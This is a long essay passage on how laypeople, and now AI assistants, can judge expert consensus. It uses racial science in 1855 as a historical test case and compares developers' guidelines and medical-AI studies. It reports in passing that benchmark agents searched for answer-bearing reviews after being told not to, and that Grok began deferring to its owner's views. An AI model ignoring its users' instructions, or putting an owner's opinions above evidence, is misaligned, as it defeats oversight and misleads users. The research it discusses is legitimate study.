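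Miller wants any consensus on questions about gender to include both men and women, because a man's sex might well affect his opinion of women. His argument is much stronger for claims about the people left out of science than for subjects like astronomy, where a man's sex gave him no obvious reason to err. A critic can object that science managed well enough without women, since astronomers were nearly all men when they found Neptune in 1846 almost exactly where calculation had placed it. Miller answers that a more varied science might have done better still, because people of different backgrounds think of different explanations, but that is hard to test.

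The experts of 1855 failed this condition completely, since the professors judging whether women could be trained had refused to train them. Climate science is not fully representative either, as women made up about a third of the climate panel's authors for its 2021–23 reports. But those authors came from some ninety countries with very different stakes in fossil fuels, and their main conclusion is not about the abilities of anyone they excluded.

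### Track records and overconfidence

Goldman thinks that past success may be a layperson's best guide to which experts to trust. In 1981 a NASA team led by James Hansen predicted that warming would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century, and it did. Ethnologists in 1855 had no comparable successes. Nott had forecast that mixed-race families would die out, but it would take generations to be sure he was wrong. Regular physicians could not show that their patients did better than their rivals' patients. Elizabeth Blackwell had already disproved any claim that no woman could complete a medical course, and James McCune Smith had disproved any claim that no Black man could master a learned profession.

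In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes recommends looking at consensus, method, evidence, values and humility. She tests these criteria on cases where scientists went wrong, including Edward Clarke's theory, based on very little evidence, that study damaged women's health.

Her point about humility also applies to Morton, who in 1849 treated his own guess about what a balanced comparison of skulls would show as confirmation of his ranking. The climate panel states its level of confidence in its findings, so readers can tell a firm result from a tentative one.

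### Which marks a reader could have used in 1855

| Mark | Does it separate the 1855 claims from global warming? | Could a reader have used it in 1855? |
|---|---|---|
| High credentials | No | Yes, but it pointed the wrong way |
| Surveys and joint statements | Yes | No, because hardly any science had them |
| Experts who did not copy one another | Yes | Partly, by tracing who cited whom |
| No stake in the answer | Partly | Yes, but dissenters had stakes too |
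| Answers to critics | Partly | Yes, if she knew the critics' work |
| Shared standards | Yes | Yes, by comparing authors |
| Varied evidence | Only after a search for contrary evidence | Only by studying the data |
| Experts include the people being judged | Yes, though the warming claim judges nobody | Yes, easily |
| Successful predictions | Yes | Yes |
| No ties to discredited theories | Yes | No |

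The last row is the clearest case of hindsight. Anderson counts it against experts if they associate with cranks, and Morton had printed a phrenologist's essay in *Crania Americana*. The essay looks damning today, but many educated people took phrenology seriously in 1839, and Anderson applies the test only to theories that the public already knows to be baseless.

Other marks were usable in principle but took a lot of work. Anderson thinks anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can assess climate scientists, but a reader in 1855 needed access to a learned library even to find Tiedemann's paper. Some philosophers doubt that the approach works even now, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up the attempt to show how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree.

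The success of some of the marks is also suspect, because philosophers and historians developed them partly by studying racism and sexism in science. Oreskes, for example, uses Clarke's theory as one of her cases. Marks drawn from such failures are bound to fit them fairly well, but may do worse on a different kind of mistake, such as the ulcer consensus, which was not about people whom the profession had excluded.

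Hindsight may also make people in the past look more careless than they were. Miller wonders whether an upper-class white man raised in Victorian England could have seen non-European peoples differently from Darwin, who in 1871 assumed they were mentally inferior. Miller is less forgiving of Darwin's views on women, because Darwin knew women who were as able as men. But an educated Englishman could have thought differently about race too, since Prichard, an English physician, had disputed much of the case for racial inferiority decades before Darwin wrote.

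The best of these tests of expert agreement was available long before modern philosophers wrote about it. In 1851, Harriet Taylor Mill objected that one part of humanity could not decide the proper sphere of another. Her objection applied directly to the medical profession, which had almost no women in it, as a reader could have checked in any medical society's membership list.

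## How present-day assistants treat scientific and medical authority

Many people now let an AI assistant weigh the experts for them, which a reader in 1855 had to do for herself. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung cites reports that more than 80 per cent of US physicians use such tools at work. He also describes relatives in South Korea who asked ChatGPT about back pain instead of seeing a doctor, even though doctors there are easy to see. Three of the companies that build assistants have published instructions relevant to how far an assistant should follow experts and official bodies.

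### What the developers ask for

Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the values it wants Claude to have. The document asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". It treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. Where people lack an empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. This is close to the evidence rule, with the spread rule for contested questions.

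Knowing what counts as a good reason is hard, and Askell and Carlsmith leave that to Claude's judgment. They also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people at once that a small nudge could make opinion more uniform. They accept that people may rely on an AI as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided this trust depends on how reliable the source is.

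The constitution makes an exception that lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear. Askell and Carlsmith ask for more care with alternative medicine because such an answer could hurt someone. In 1855, a slaveholder could have asked an assistant for the signs of drapetomania. An accurate summary of Cartwright that didn't address whether the disease existed would have told him when to whip the people he enslaved.

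OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has changed several times. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a February version that stressed intellectual freedom. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asked its models to default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules, which include taking an objective point of view and presenting "perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both were user-level rules, which a user could override.

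On personal medical questions, the October 2025 version deferred to licensed professionals. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who feels dizzy on standing up. The approved answer describes the typical cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and explains when to see a doctor. Simply diagnosing the user with this is a violation. In another example, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by ethnicity and parents' education. Refusing to answer is a violation. The approved answer gives the testing body's figures and adds that income and access to good schools help to explain the differences, a caution about causes that Morton's readers did not get with his averages.

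OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which is built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in this version includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. Professional norms protect patients when the norms are good, but in 1850 they kept Harriot Hunt out of Harvard's lecture room.

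xAI was the most hostile to authority in its prompts for its assistant, Grok. In May 2025, according to *xAI Publishes Grok System Prompts*, it told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In early July it added that Grok should assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as the fact-checking site PolitiFact reports. Antisemitic posts followed within days. The timing doesn't prove that the new wording caused them. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of a prompt from the following week, requires such claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

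After Grok was told to distrust authority, it deferred less to the mainstream but began deferring to its owner, Elon Musk, who is not an expert on most of what people ask about. xAI found that when a user asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The programmer Simon Willison identified xAI's main remedy as a new line telling Grok that its responses must come from its own independent analysis.

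| Instructions | Versions | Treatment of authority | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | January 2026 | May contradict experts and official bodies on good evidence | Evidence rule, with the spread rule where consensus is lacking |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | February 2025 to October 2026 | Objective by default; leaves definitive medical advice to professionals | Spread rule |
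| Grok's prompts | May to July 2025 | Suspicious of mainstream sources; asks for empirical evidence | Evidence rule, with expert opinion marked down in advance |

None of the three companies has made the majority rule or the official-source rule its general policy. But a model learns most of what it knows from text that experts wrote or influenced, so it could follow the majority without being told to. The companies treat the documents as aims. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec.

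### False claims in a doctor's voice

In 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on whether 20 language models would accept false medical claims. Some of the more than 3.4 million prompts contained real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one invented recommendation, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Others contained health myths from Reddit or short cases written by physicians. The researchers worded each claim neutrally and in ten other ways, each using a familiar kind of bad argument. In one version, a senior clinician vouched for the claim.

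The models accepted about 32 per cent of the false claims when the wording was neutral. They accepted nearly half of those in hospital notes and only about 9 per cent of those from Reddit. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of medical authority, because the claims also differed. Reddit's health myths are well known, and the models had probably been trained on many articles debunking them, whereas the researchers had made up the recommendations in the hospital notes, so nobody had debunked those. A hospital note is also usually more reliable than a Reddit post, so some extra trust is reasonable.

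Adding an authority's endorsement to the same claims is a fairer test, and it raised the models' acceptance only from about 32 to 35 per cent. By contrast, telling the models that many people believed a claim cut acceptance to about 12 per cent, perhaps because online misinformation so often appeals to popularity.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, separated the source label from the content more cleanly. They gave four models two-choice questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgment, along with answers attributed to friends, human experts or other AI models. The models shifted most towards the answers attributed to experts, even when those answers were wrong. A model can check a reading comprehension answer against the passage, so one following the evidence rule would give the label little weight there and defer only on questions it can't check.

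### Race-based medicine in chatbots

Omiye and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine*, tested whether chatbots repeat old claims about Black patients' bodies. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, repeating each one five times because a chatbot's answers can vary. Some questions were about false beliefs that earlier research had found among American medical trainees, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin. Others asked how to calculate kidney function or lung capacity. All four models gave some race-based answers.

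The kidney question shows how such a claim can affect treatment. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and doctors often justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle. A result below 60 that lasts three months indicates chronic kidney disease. For a patient with a result of 52, the formula gives

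52 × 1.159 = 60.3

if the patient is Black, which is just above the limit. The same blood test would therefore show disease in a white patient and none in a Black one. Some of the chatbots repeated the claim about muscle.

On this question, the chatbots had probably followed the experts too closely. The two main American kidney societies recommended a formula without race in September 2021, the month when most of the training text for ChatGPT and GPT-4 ended, and lung specialists did not advise dropping race until 2023. The models had learned from decades of textbooks and papers that treated both adjustments for race as correct. An assistant that deferred to most medical experts of 2021 would have given many of the same answers.

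The beliefs about skin are a different kind of mistake, because no modern textbook taught them as standard practice. The models seem to have learned a prejudice that circulates in the medical profession, as a student might.

A model can give the right answer about race and still treat patients differently. In 2025 another Mount Sinai team reported in *Nature Medicine* on nine models that each judged 1,000 emergency cases. The team kept each case's medical details fixed and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or gay than for the same patients without those labels. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec applies the same logic to two identical proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, which must get the same score.

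The chatbots of 2023 are out of date, and newer ones may well pass the nine questions, which have been public for three years. The test with changed descriptions is harder to pass by learning the expected answer, because no single reply looks wrong.

### When a government body contradicts the research

On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had previously stated there that vaccines do not cause autism. It now called this "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, with an asterisk, because of an agreement with a senator.

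A large study can show how big an effect could be, though no study can rule out an effect of every size. In a study of 657,461 children published in 2019, Danish researchers compared those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with those who had not. The vaccinated children had 0.93 times the rate of autism diagnoses, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The data were therefore hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2 per cent. About one in a hundred of the children received a diagnosis, so a 2 per cent increase would mean two extra cases in every 10,000 children.

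The CDC's new text focused on other vaccines that infants receive, which that study did not compare. Many of them contain small amounts of aluminium. In 2025 another Danish study, which covered 1.2 million children, found no higher rate of autism among those who had received more aluminium from vaccines by age two. Nearly all the children had received some, so the study compared larger doses with smaller ones and provided less evidence about receiving none, though this limitation is not evidence of harm.

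An assistant following the official-source rule would have changed its answer on 19 November, although no new study had appeared. It could also have quoted either the heading or the text beneath it. A designer could tell it to follow the World Health Organization instead, which still held that vaccines do not cause autism, but choosing between official bodies requires some way of judging them. Under Anthropic's sentence about official bodies, Claude should report the CDC's new position if a user asks about it and still say that the evidence is strongly against a link.

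Two months earlier, the US government had also blamed autism on the painkiller acetaminophen (Tylenol, or paracetamol in Britain). On 22 September President Trump told pregnant women to avoid it. The same day the Food and Drug Administration wrote to doctors that nobody had established a causal link. Some studies had found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took the drug, but mothers take it because they are ill or in pain, and the illness could be the cause. In a 2024 study of 2.5 million Swedish children, those whose mothers had taken the drug were about 5 per cent more likely to have autism, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings.

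That September, the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* compared eight AI tools' answers about how safe the drug is in pregnancy. ChatGPT, Gemini and two research tools, Elicit and Consensus, explained that the reason for taking the drug might account for the risk, which was the point a worried patient most needed to hear. Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, SciSpace and OpenEvidence left this out, and Copilot's answer was especially alarming.

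All eight tools rejected the belief, held by many American police officers, that briefly touching fentanyl, a powerful opioid, can put them in hospital, though Claude did so tepidly. On homeopathy for colds and similar infections, ChatGPT set out the views of homeopaths and of scientists and let the user choose, while Copilot listed homeopathy's "reported benefits". The spread rule produces answers like ChatGPT's when nobody tells the assistant how strong each side's evidence is. One person put four questions to each tool, so these results can show that a failure happens but not how often.

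### Counting papers

Consensus, one of the research tools in that comparison, comes close to automating the majority rule. It searches the academic literature and summarises what it finds, reading the abstracts of up to ten papers in its free mode. For some questions it also shows a coloured bar, the Consensus Meter, with how many papers answer yes, possibly, mixed or no.

The McGill Office for Science and Society found that the bar often contradicted the text beside it. When asked whether ivermectin, a drug against parasites, can treat cancer, the tool showed a bar that was mostly yes, although according to the text there was too little evidence in humans. The bar gives every paper the same weight. In a hypothetical case where seven experiments on cells or mice found an effect and three good trials in patients found none, it would show 70 per cent in favour, even though only the trials can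 show whether the treatment works in patients. Any count that ignores the quality of studies has the same fault.

The count also depends on who writes papers. People who believe in ear acupuncture publish studies of it in journals, while most of its critics write for blogs and magazines. Consensus doesn't search those, and it reported that ear acupuncture had "some health benefits". Counting printed opinions on race in 1855 would have had a similar bias, because the men who cared enough about race to write a book on it mostly believed in a hierarchy.

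The wording of a question also changed the answer. Asking about the "benefits" of cupping, in which a therapist applies suction cups to the skin, produced a favorable answer, while asking about the "scientific consensus" on it produced a more cautious one based on different papers. People who already believe in a treatment are likely to ask about its benefits, so they get an answer that supports their belief.

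Repeating a question could also change the answer. When asked three times about acetaminophen in pregnancy, the free mode mentioned the mother's illness as a possible explanation only once. When Amy Bergeron, a Montreal librarian, asked about two ways of rebuilding the mouth after cancer surgery, the free and paid modes disagreed about which had more complications. The two modes agreed when the McGill author later tried the same question. Consensus did avoid inventing sources. It found nothing on two fake papers that a US government health report had cited, and it identified a famous hoax about quantum gravity.

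### Writing a conclusion from the evidence

An assistant following the evidence rule has to do more than count. Jung and two colleagues at Princeton built SciConBench to test whether AI agents can search the web, weigh conflicting studies and write a sound conclusion. It has about 9,110 questions, each paired with the conclusion of a systematic review by Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews of medical evidence have a very high reputation. The researchers split each agent's answer and each Cochrane conclusion into single facts and compared them. They measured precision, P, which is how far the agent's facts agree with the review, and recall, R, which is how much of the review the agent covered. They then combined the two:

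F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, about what an agent would score if it got half its facts right and covered a quarter of the review. The system dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

The agents earned that score after the researchers blocked the Cochrane reviews and other pages that might give the answers away. The researchers did this because agents had looked for the reviews even after being told not to. Every system did worse without those pages, so some of what had looked like weighing evidence was copying other people's conclusions. Copying from Cochrane would often be the best way for an assistant to help a patient. But a dissenter needs an assistant to recognize when the experts' summary is wrong, which it can't do if it depends on that summary.

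Tools already in use did not copy reliably either. Jung and his colleagues tested Google's AI Overview, Google's AI Mode and OpenEvidence, which its makers sell to doctors, and left the Cochrane reviews within reach:

| Tool | Answers with at least one claim that contradicts Cochrane |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 59.0% |

A single contradiction in a long answer may be trivial, so these figures don't mean that half the answers would have misled a patient. The benchmark also treats Cochrane's conclusion as correct, so an agent that found a new trial and rightly departed from an old review would lose marks. An assistant graded against Morton's conclusions would likewise have lost marks for agreeing with Tiedemann.

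Agreement among doctors could also become weaker evidence as they use these tools. If many physicians take a conclusion from the same assistant, a patient who asks three of them may not get three independent opinions. The McGill Office for Science and Society expects researchers to use AI to write systematic reviews as well. Later assistants would then use those reviews as expert evidence, and could repeat an earlier model's mistake with a journal article to support it.

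## Rules for deferring to scientific consensus, compared

An assistant judging expert agreement can make two mistakes. It can endorse a false consensus, as it would have done in 1855 if it had applied the majority rule to claims about race and mental ability. It can also undermine a sound one, for example by telling a worried parent that scientists are evenly split on whether vaccines cause autism. A design that avoids one mistake tends to make the other more often, so a fair comparison has to count both.

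### Counting both mistakes

In an example with invented numbers, experts agree on 1,000 claims, 20 of which are unsound. An assistant following the evidence rule checks the published data and reasoning behind each claim and flags any that look faulty. It flags 60 per cent of the unsound claims, but also 5 per cent of the sound ones, perhaps because a paper omits a step or has a confusing table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
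|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound claims | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Of the 61 flags, 49 are mistaken. Most positive results are also false alarms when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. A flag still raises the chance that a consensus is unsound from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 5, while a claim that passes the check has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound.

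To compare all four designs, suppose also that public bodies repeat the experts' view except on 10 sound claims, where politicians have overruled them. Suppose too that someone has published dissent from 15 of the unsound claims and 300 of the sound ones, and that the spread-rule assistant lists both sides without saying how strong each is.

| Design | Unsound claims endorsed | Sound claims undermined |
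|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 20 | 0 |
| Official-source rule | 20 | 10 |
| Spread rule, sides unweighted | 5 | 300 |
| Evidence rule, rejecting every flagged claim | 8 | 49 |

The majority rule produces 20 mistakes, compared with 57 for the evidence rule. By rejecting every flagged claim, the evidence rule prevents 12 false endorsements but adds 49 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if endorsing an unsound claim does more than about four times (49 ÷ 12) as much harm as undermining a sound one. This could easily be true of a claim that slaveholders rely on, but probably not of most claims in chemistry.

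The evidence rule does much better if the assistant treats a flag as a reason to say something and not as a verdict. For a single flag, it could write:

> Most specialists accept this, and they are probably right. But the largest study seems to count some patients twice, and I couldn't find a reply to that criticism. If an important decision depends on this, I suggest asking a specialist about that point.

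The user learns from the answer that the experts are probably right, and she gets a fault she can check. Saying "the experts are wrong" would be false four times out of five. Saying "experts disagree" might also be false, because the assistant may be the only one to have noticed the problem. Saying vaguely that questions remain would make her doubt the claim without helping her decide whether it is true.

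A second check can justify firmer wording. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will flag about 7 of the 12 unsound claims again but only 2 or 3 of the 49 sound ones, so about three in four claims that fail both checks will be unsound. Asking the same model twice would not achieve this, since it would probably misread the same table in the same way.

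The reliability of a flag also depends on the kind of claim. Suppose that in fields whose experts have excluded the people they judge, 200 of 1,000 consensuses are unsound. The same check would then produce 120 correct flags and 40 mistaken ones. An assistant should therefore take a flag more seriously when the agreement lacks the usual signs of trustworthiness. But nobody knows the real proportions, and a developer could get almost any answer by choosing convenient ones.

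### What the answers could look like

"Check the evidence" is too vague an instruction to build from. A developer could break it into smaller habits, beginning with how the assistant reads the question. Someone who asks whether Black people have weaker lungs is asking what the measurements show, what explains them, whether one group is inferior and what doctors should do. Evidence on one of these does not settle the others, so the assistant should separate them:

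Breathing tests give lower average readings for Black people than for white people. Nobody has established why, though living conditions may be part of the reason. The readings don't show that either group has naturally better lungs. Whether laboratories should adjust for race depends on which method helps patients more.

Experts may agree on one part of a question and disagree on the next. The assistant should report how broad the agreement is on each part, and how it knows:

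Specialists broadly agree on the measurements but not on the cause. Their main American society recommends equations that ignore race, though some specialists disagreed. This is my reading of published papers, because I haven't found a survey.

Tracing a claim to its original data, or in mathematics to its proof, can show that researchers in a field believe something they have not established. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* gave a method that needs only about n log n, confirming a 1971 conjecture. For million-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

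Many computer scientists believed that no method could do better. Part of the attraction seems to have been aesthetic, as Communications of the ACM reports that they found the slightly slower previous record "disturbingly inelegant". Four researchers did prove a matching lower limit, but cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* points out that their proof assumed an unproved conjecture about sending data through networks. In 2025, an assistant that had traced the claim could have answered:

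> Nobody has found a method faster than n log n, and many computer scientists doubt that one exists. But nobody has proved that it doesn't. The best-known argument assumes a conjecture about networks that is still open.

The assistant should also name informed dissent and give its reasons. A dissenter is informed if she engages with the data, whatever her credentials, since a list of credentialed dissenters in 1855 would have left out Frederick Douglass. Asked whether acetaminophen in pregnancy causes autism, the assistant could say:

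> The drug probably doesn't cause autism. Some studies found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took it, but in a large Swedish study the difference disappeared when researchers compared siblings. Those who still suspect a link reply that comparing siblings can hide a small effect if the records of who took the drug are poor.

Some claims would justify restricting people if they were true, and the assistant should ask for stronger evidence before recommending that anyone act on them. If a mistaken restriction does H units of harm and a justified one does B units of good, restricting people makes sense only when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

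H ÷ (H + B)

When the harm is nine times the good, the claim must be at least 90 per cent likely. This higher standard applies to the recommendation and not to the facts, which the assistant should still report plainly. To an employer who wants to bar people over sixty from warehouse work, it could say:

> Average strength does fall with age, but it varies widely among sixty-year-olds, and many could do this job. You can test whether an applicant can lift the boxes, and the average gives you no good reason to turn away someone who can.

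Finally, an assistant can help a dissenter to build and test a case without endorsing it. Suppose that a nurse thinks her hospital keeps elderly patients in bed too long after surgery, against the standard advice:

> I think the standard advice is more likely to be right, but your best argument against it is that the trials behind it enrolled younger patients. You could compare patients on your ward who got up early with equally ill patients who didn't, because people will otherwise object that sicker patients stay in bed longer. It would help to decide now what result would change your mind.

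The nurse gets a better argument than she had, and a way to find out that she is wrong.

### Objections from false balance to developers' bias

Journalists have long seen the harm that reporting both sides can do. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Slightly more than half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Even if every quotation was accurate, such coverage could give readers a false idea of what climate scientists thought.

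This objection defeats the unweighted spread rule, which undermined 300 sound claims in the example. It has less force against an assistant that says how many specialists hold each view and how strong each side's reasons are. Readers may still remember the dispute and forget the proportions, so the assistant should put the better-supported answer first and leave out dissent that has no bearing on what the user asked.

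People can also create dissent on purpose. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and cigarette companies paid for research that kept the dangers of smoking looking unsettled. In the worked example, suppose that paid criticism makes the assistant flag 15 per cent of sound claims instead of 5. It would then raise 147 false alarms and the same 12 correct ones, so only about one flag in thirteen would be right. AI could make such criticism cheaper to produce by writing the papers.

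The assistant can guard against sponsored criticism by examining it as closely as it examines the consensus. It can ask who paid for the criticism, whether ten critical papers all reuse one dataset, and whether the critics have answered replies to their work. It shouldn't dismiss a paper because of its funding alone, since a paid critic can still find a real mistake. But it can refuse to count ten papers from one sponsor as ten independent opinions.

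Present-day advocates of racial hierarchy are the hardest case for an assistant that promises dissenters a fair hearing, because it seems bound to give them one too. They often present themselves as dissenters silenced by a fearful establishment, and they could cite the 1850s as proof that experts can be wrong about race.

The argument deserves a hearing, but opposition from experts is not evidence that a claim is true. Someone who dissented from all 1,000 claims in the example would be wrong 98 per cent of the time. Douglass and McCune Smith deserved to be believed on particular points because they had evidence, such as Morton's own description of the Egyptians or a census entry that could not be true. The advocates' main thesis is also the one that most experts held in 1855, which doesn't refute it but does undermine the comparison with Douglass.

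The assistant then has to answer the argument itself. One common version is that genes explain much of the variation in intelligence scores within a group, so they probably explain the gap between the averages of two groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin showed in 1970 why this does not follow. In his example, someone sows one handful of seed from a mixed sack in rich soil and another handful in poor soil. The soil within each plot is uniform, so differences in height within a plot come from the seeds' genes, but the difference between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil.

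Average scores on intelligence tests also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Over fifty years, that is about 15 points, roughly the gap between Black and white Americans that these writers have usually cited. The rise shows that a gap of that size need not be inborn, though it does not establish what caused this one.

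Helping a user build his case is hardest to defend here. An assistant could reasonably find data for him, set out the strongest objections to his case and suggest what evidence would count against it, while declining to write a one-sided pamphlet for excluding people. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would protect nobody from the argument and would support claims of persecution.

The evidence rule lets developers present their own opinions as scientific judgment. A company that dislikes a finding can train its assistant to see flaws in the studies behind it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points to an old argument in the philosophy of science that drawing a conclusion always involves a value judgment about how much error and harm to accept. It also cites Dotan and Milli's argument that the benchmarks researchers use to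 measure AI models contain assumptions about what a successful model is. A developer therefore cannot remove values from the judgment by adding a benchmark.

Outsiders can test an assistant for bias by writing two reports with the same methods, sample size and flaws but opposite conclusions, only one of which the developer would probably welcome. An assistant that points out the small sample only in the unwelcome report is biased. The test will miss a bias that affects both reports equally, such as a habit of trusting large studies too much. The majority rule is also open to the objection, because somebody at the company has to decide who counts as an expert.

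### When the model is better than the experts

The case for deferring to experts assumes that they know more than whoever is doubting them. In some fields, experts no longer know more than AI models. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to verify and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars.

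At first Astra appeared to have missed several more problems, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra was right in each case. Its only real failure was a problem that no model solved, which asked for the equation behind a given curve.

In the same test, Astra solved 46 problems without web search but wrongly called two of the others impossible, which is the same kind of mistake as flagging a sound consensus. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the 50 even with web search, so its disagreement would give a physicist little reason to recheck her work. A developer needs to measure how often a particular model is right when it contradicts experts before deciding how firmly it should contradict them.

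Written tests have had similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote to be extremely hard. It traced 86 of 98 rejected questions to errors in the test, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. With the faulty questions removed, one model's average score rose from 47 to 79 per cent. Training a model to match the original answers would have taught it to repeat the experts' mistakes.

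An expert's solution to an exam question is not a consensus, though, because few other people have tried to find fault with it. The widespread expert belief that multiplication takes at least n log n steps was closer to one. In a paper dated 23 September 2026, OpenAI described an algorithm, found by AI, that multiplies in slightly fewer steps than that. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning faster only for numbers too large to matter in practice, and notes that it is already not the best possible. The algorithm still showed that the belief was false. Vitalik also lists an AI disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

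In fields like these, greater ability makes an assistant's objections more likely to be right. If a check catches 60 per cent of the unsound claims in the example, most of its flags will be right if it flags fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the sound ones. If it caught 90 per cent and flagged only 0.5 per cent, nearly four out of five flags would be right. An assistant with that record could say that the experts had probably made a mistake, and show where.

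A track record has to come from questions whose answers someone can check. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, and a physicist can redo a calculation. Nobody can do the same for a claim that two groups of people differ in inborn ability, because no experimenter can give both groups the same upbringing. A model can therefore score 98 per cent in physics and still have no known error rate on claims about inborn ability.

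Models also learn from experts' publications. Chandra and colleagues found that most agents' scores changed little without web access, and infer that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature. Such a model's agreement with the literature therefore adds little independent support. In physics, a calculation can expose a memorised error, but a model may repeat an old textbook's assumption about race or sex without being checked against a contradicting result.

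Greater ability should still help with the parts of such questions that anyone can check. A strong model can check whether a table adds up, whether a cited study measured what the citing paper claims, and whether two groups differed in age or income. These checks would have exposed the errors in the insanity figures of 1840. They can't explain why two groups differ, and a more able model may just write a more persuasive guess. A user should therefore trust the model more on arithmetic than on causes.

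### Testing a design on old evidence

Developers don't have to wait decades to find out which design handles false consensuses best. They could test each one on disputes that later evidence has settled:

1. Choose a date and collect claims that experts agreed on then, including many that have survived and some that have not.
2. Give the assistant only what people could have read by that date, with the original tables and the dissenters' writings.
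3. Ask it how likely each claim is to be true, and why.
4. Count both kinds of mistake, and check whether it found the real fault.

The fourth step matters because an assistant could reject Morton's ranking for a bad reason, such as assuming that he faked his measurements. Without the sound claims, an assistant that doubted everything would get a perfect score.

There may be too few historical cases for a precise result. With 200 sound claims, a measured false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 false consensuses, a measured detection rate of 60 per cent could mean a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Classifying past claims as sound or false also relies on today's opinion, which might itself be wrong.

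Hindsight is a bigger obstacle. A modern model's training text already shows that the claim about Black people and insanity was false, so the model's scepticism doesn't show how it would treat a false consensus today. Luo and colleagues consider a strict date limit on the training text the cleanest solution, but the historical language models they compared still get too few facts right to weigh Tiedemann against Morton. The researchers tested several on events since 1700. On events before each model's cutoff, Talkie gave the right year and some correct detail 34.5 per cent of the time, the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2 per cent, and TimeCapsule never.

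Later text also gets past the date filters. TypewriterLM's training data should contain nothing from after 1913, but one of its answers drew on a source that discussed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to library records, which can date every volume of a journal by its first. They warn that later social values may have leaked too and would be hard to detect. Values from the 1960s could make a model appear to have rejected the racial science of its period on its own.

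A good dated test would also reward an assistant for admitting that the evidence could not settle a question, as an honest assistant in 1855 would have had to admit about group averages. Underwood and colleagues include questions that a model should decline because the answer was not yet known. TimeCapsule shows why such questions are needed. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked it about a computer, it described a "hypertrophied lung", apparently because its texts linked computation with statistics of disease. They value such answers as clues to how the period's texts connected ideas, but an assistant that answered a patient this way would be dangerous.

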